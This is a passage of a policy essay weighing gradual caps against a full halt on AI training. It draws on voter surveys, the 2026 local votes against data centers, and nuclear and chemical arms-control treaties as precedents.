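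The banking comparison is useful because it separates how strict a rule is from who enforces it. Amodei's later plan would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period, which addresses part of Karpf's objection, but Sacks objected to the plan with that power included. A government could make either a growth cap or a halt compulsory, so Karpf's criticism doesn't favor one over the other.

Voters seem to share some of this distrust. The AI Policy Institute found that they preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, AI companies came fourth among the groups people wanted to decide how to develop advanced AI, behind scientific organisations and national regulators. A gradual limit designed by the companies themselves might therefore be easy to adopt but hard to defend later.

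The two sides disagree partly because they expect AI to improve at different rates. Mowshowitz observes that opponents of the July letter want AI to advance quickly, but that the speed they imagine is no higher than most signatories would allow. People who expect steady improvement see any limit as a loss, even one that people who expect explosive improvement would consider a modest precaution. Support for a limit could therefore rise suddenly if AI started to improve as fast as Hammond expects.

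### The votes against data centers

In November 2026, US voters imposed limits on data centers, one part of the AI industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict construction in various ways. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

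Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. They were voting on what gets built near their homes, and people who reject a local data center may still be happy to use a better model trained elsewhere. The results are therefore weak evidence of support for limiting training. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey likewise found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them.

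The votes do show that people will support an outright refusal when they can see what it protects. AI came last among issues in the September poll, yet voters in many towns turned out against data centers. The main benefit of a limit on training is harder to see, because it is the prevention of a catastrophe, while people can easily see that companies are no longer releasing better products.

Many people prefer regulated local data centers to a ban on them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% would ban local data centers if the alternative were data centers with no AI rules. When the alternative included safety rules and protections for workers, support for the ban fell by a third, to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data centers.

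### Treaties that lasted and treaties that didn't

Advocates of limits on AI often compare them to arms control. If Anyone Builds It cites several treaties as precedents for its draft treaty. At first sight, outright bans seem to have lasted best. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193. Treaties that set numerical ceilings have not lasted as well. Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the last of the START agreements on nuclear arms expired in 2026.

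This gives little encouragement for a hard stop, because the treaties placed different burdens on different countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and banned other countries from acquiring them. START limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each. A halt in AI would combine the two burdens, since the leading powers themselves would have to give up progress in a technology they consider vital. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. Such a record may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but MIRI thinks a single superintelligence built in violation of a treaty could kill everyone.

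The history of nuclear inspections supports a gradual approach more than a hard stop. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty could assign inspections to an existing agency. The START arms-reduction treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. No comparable agency exists for AI, so a government that wanted a durable halt would have to create one quickly or start with a more limited measure.

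Nardo's climate comparison points to a different danger, which is that every AI developer could endorse a growth target for decades and still train models as large as it would have without the target. Governments have been able to keep endorsing the 2°C goal partly because it does not commit any of them to a particular cut in emissions.
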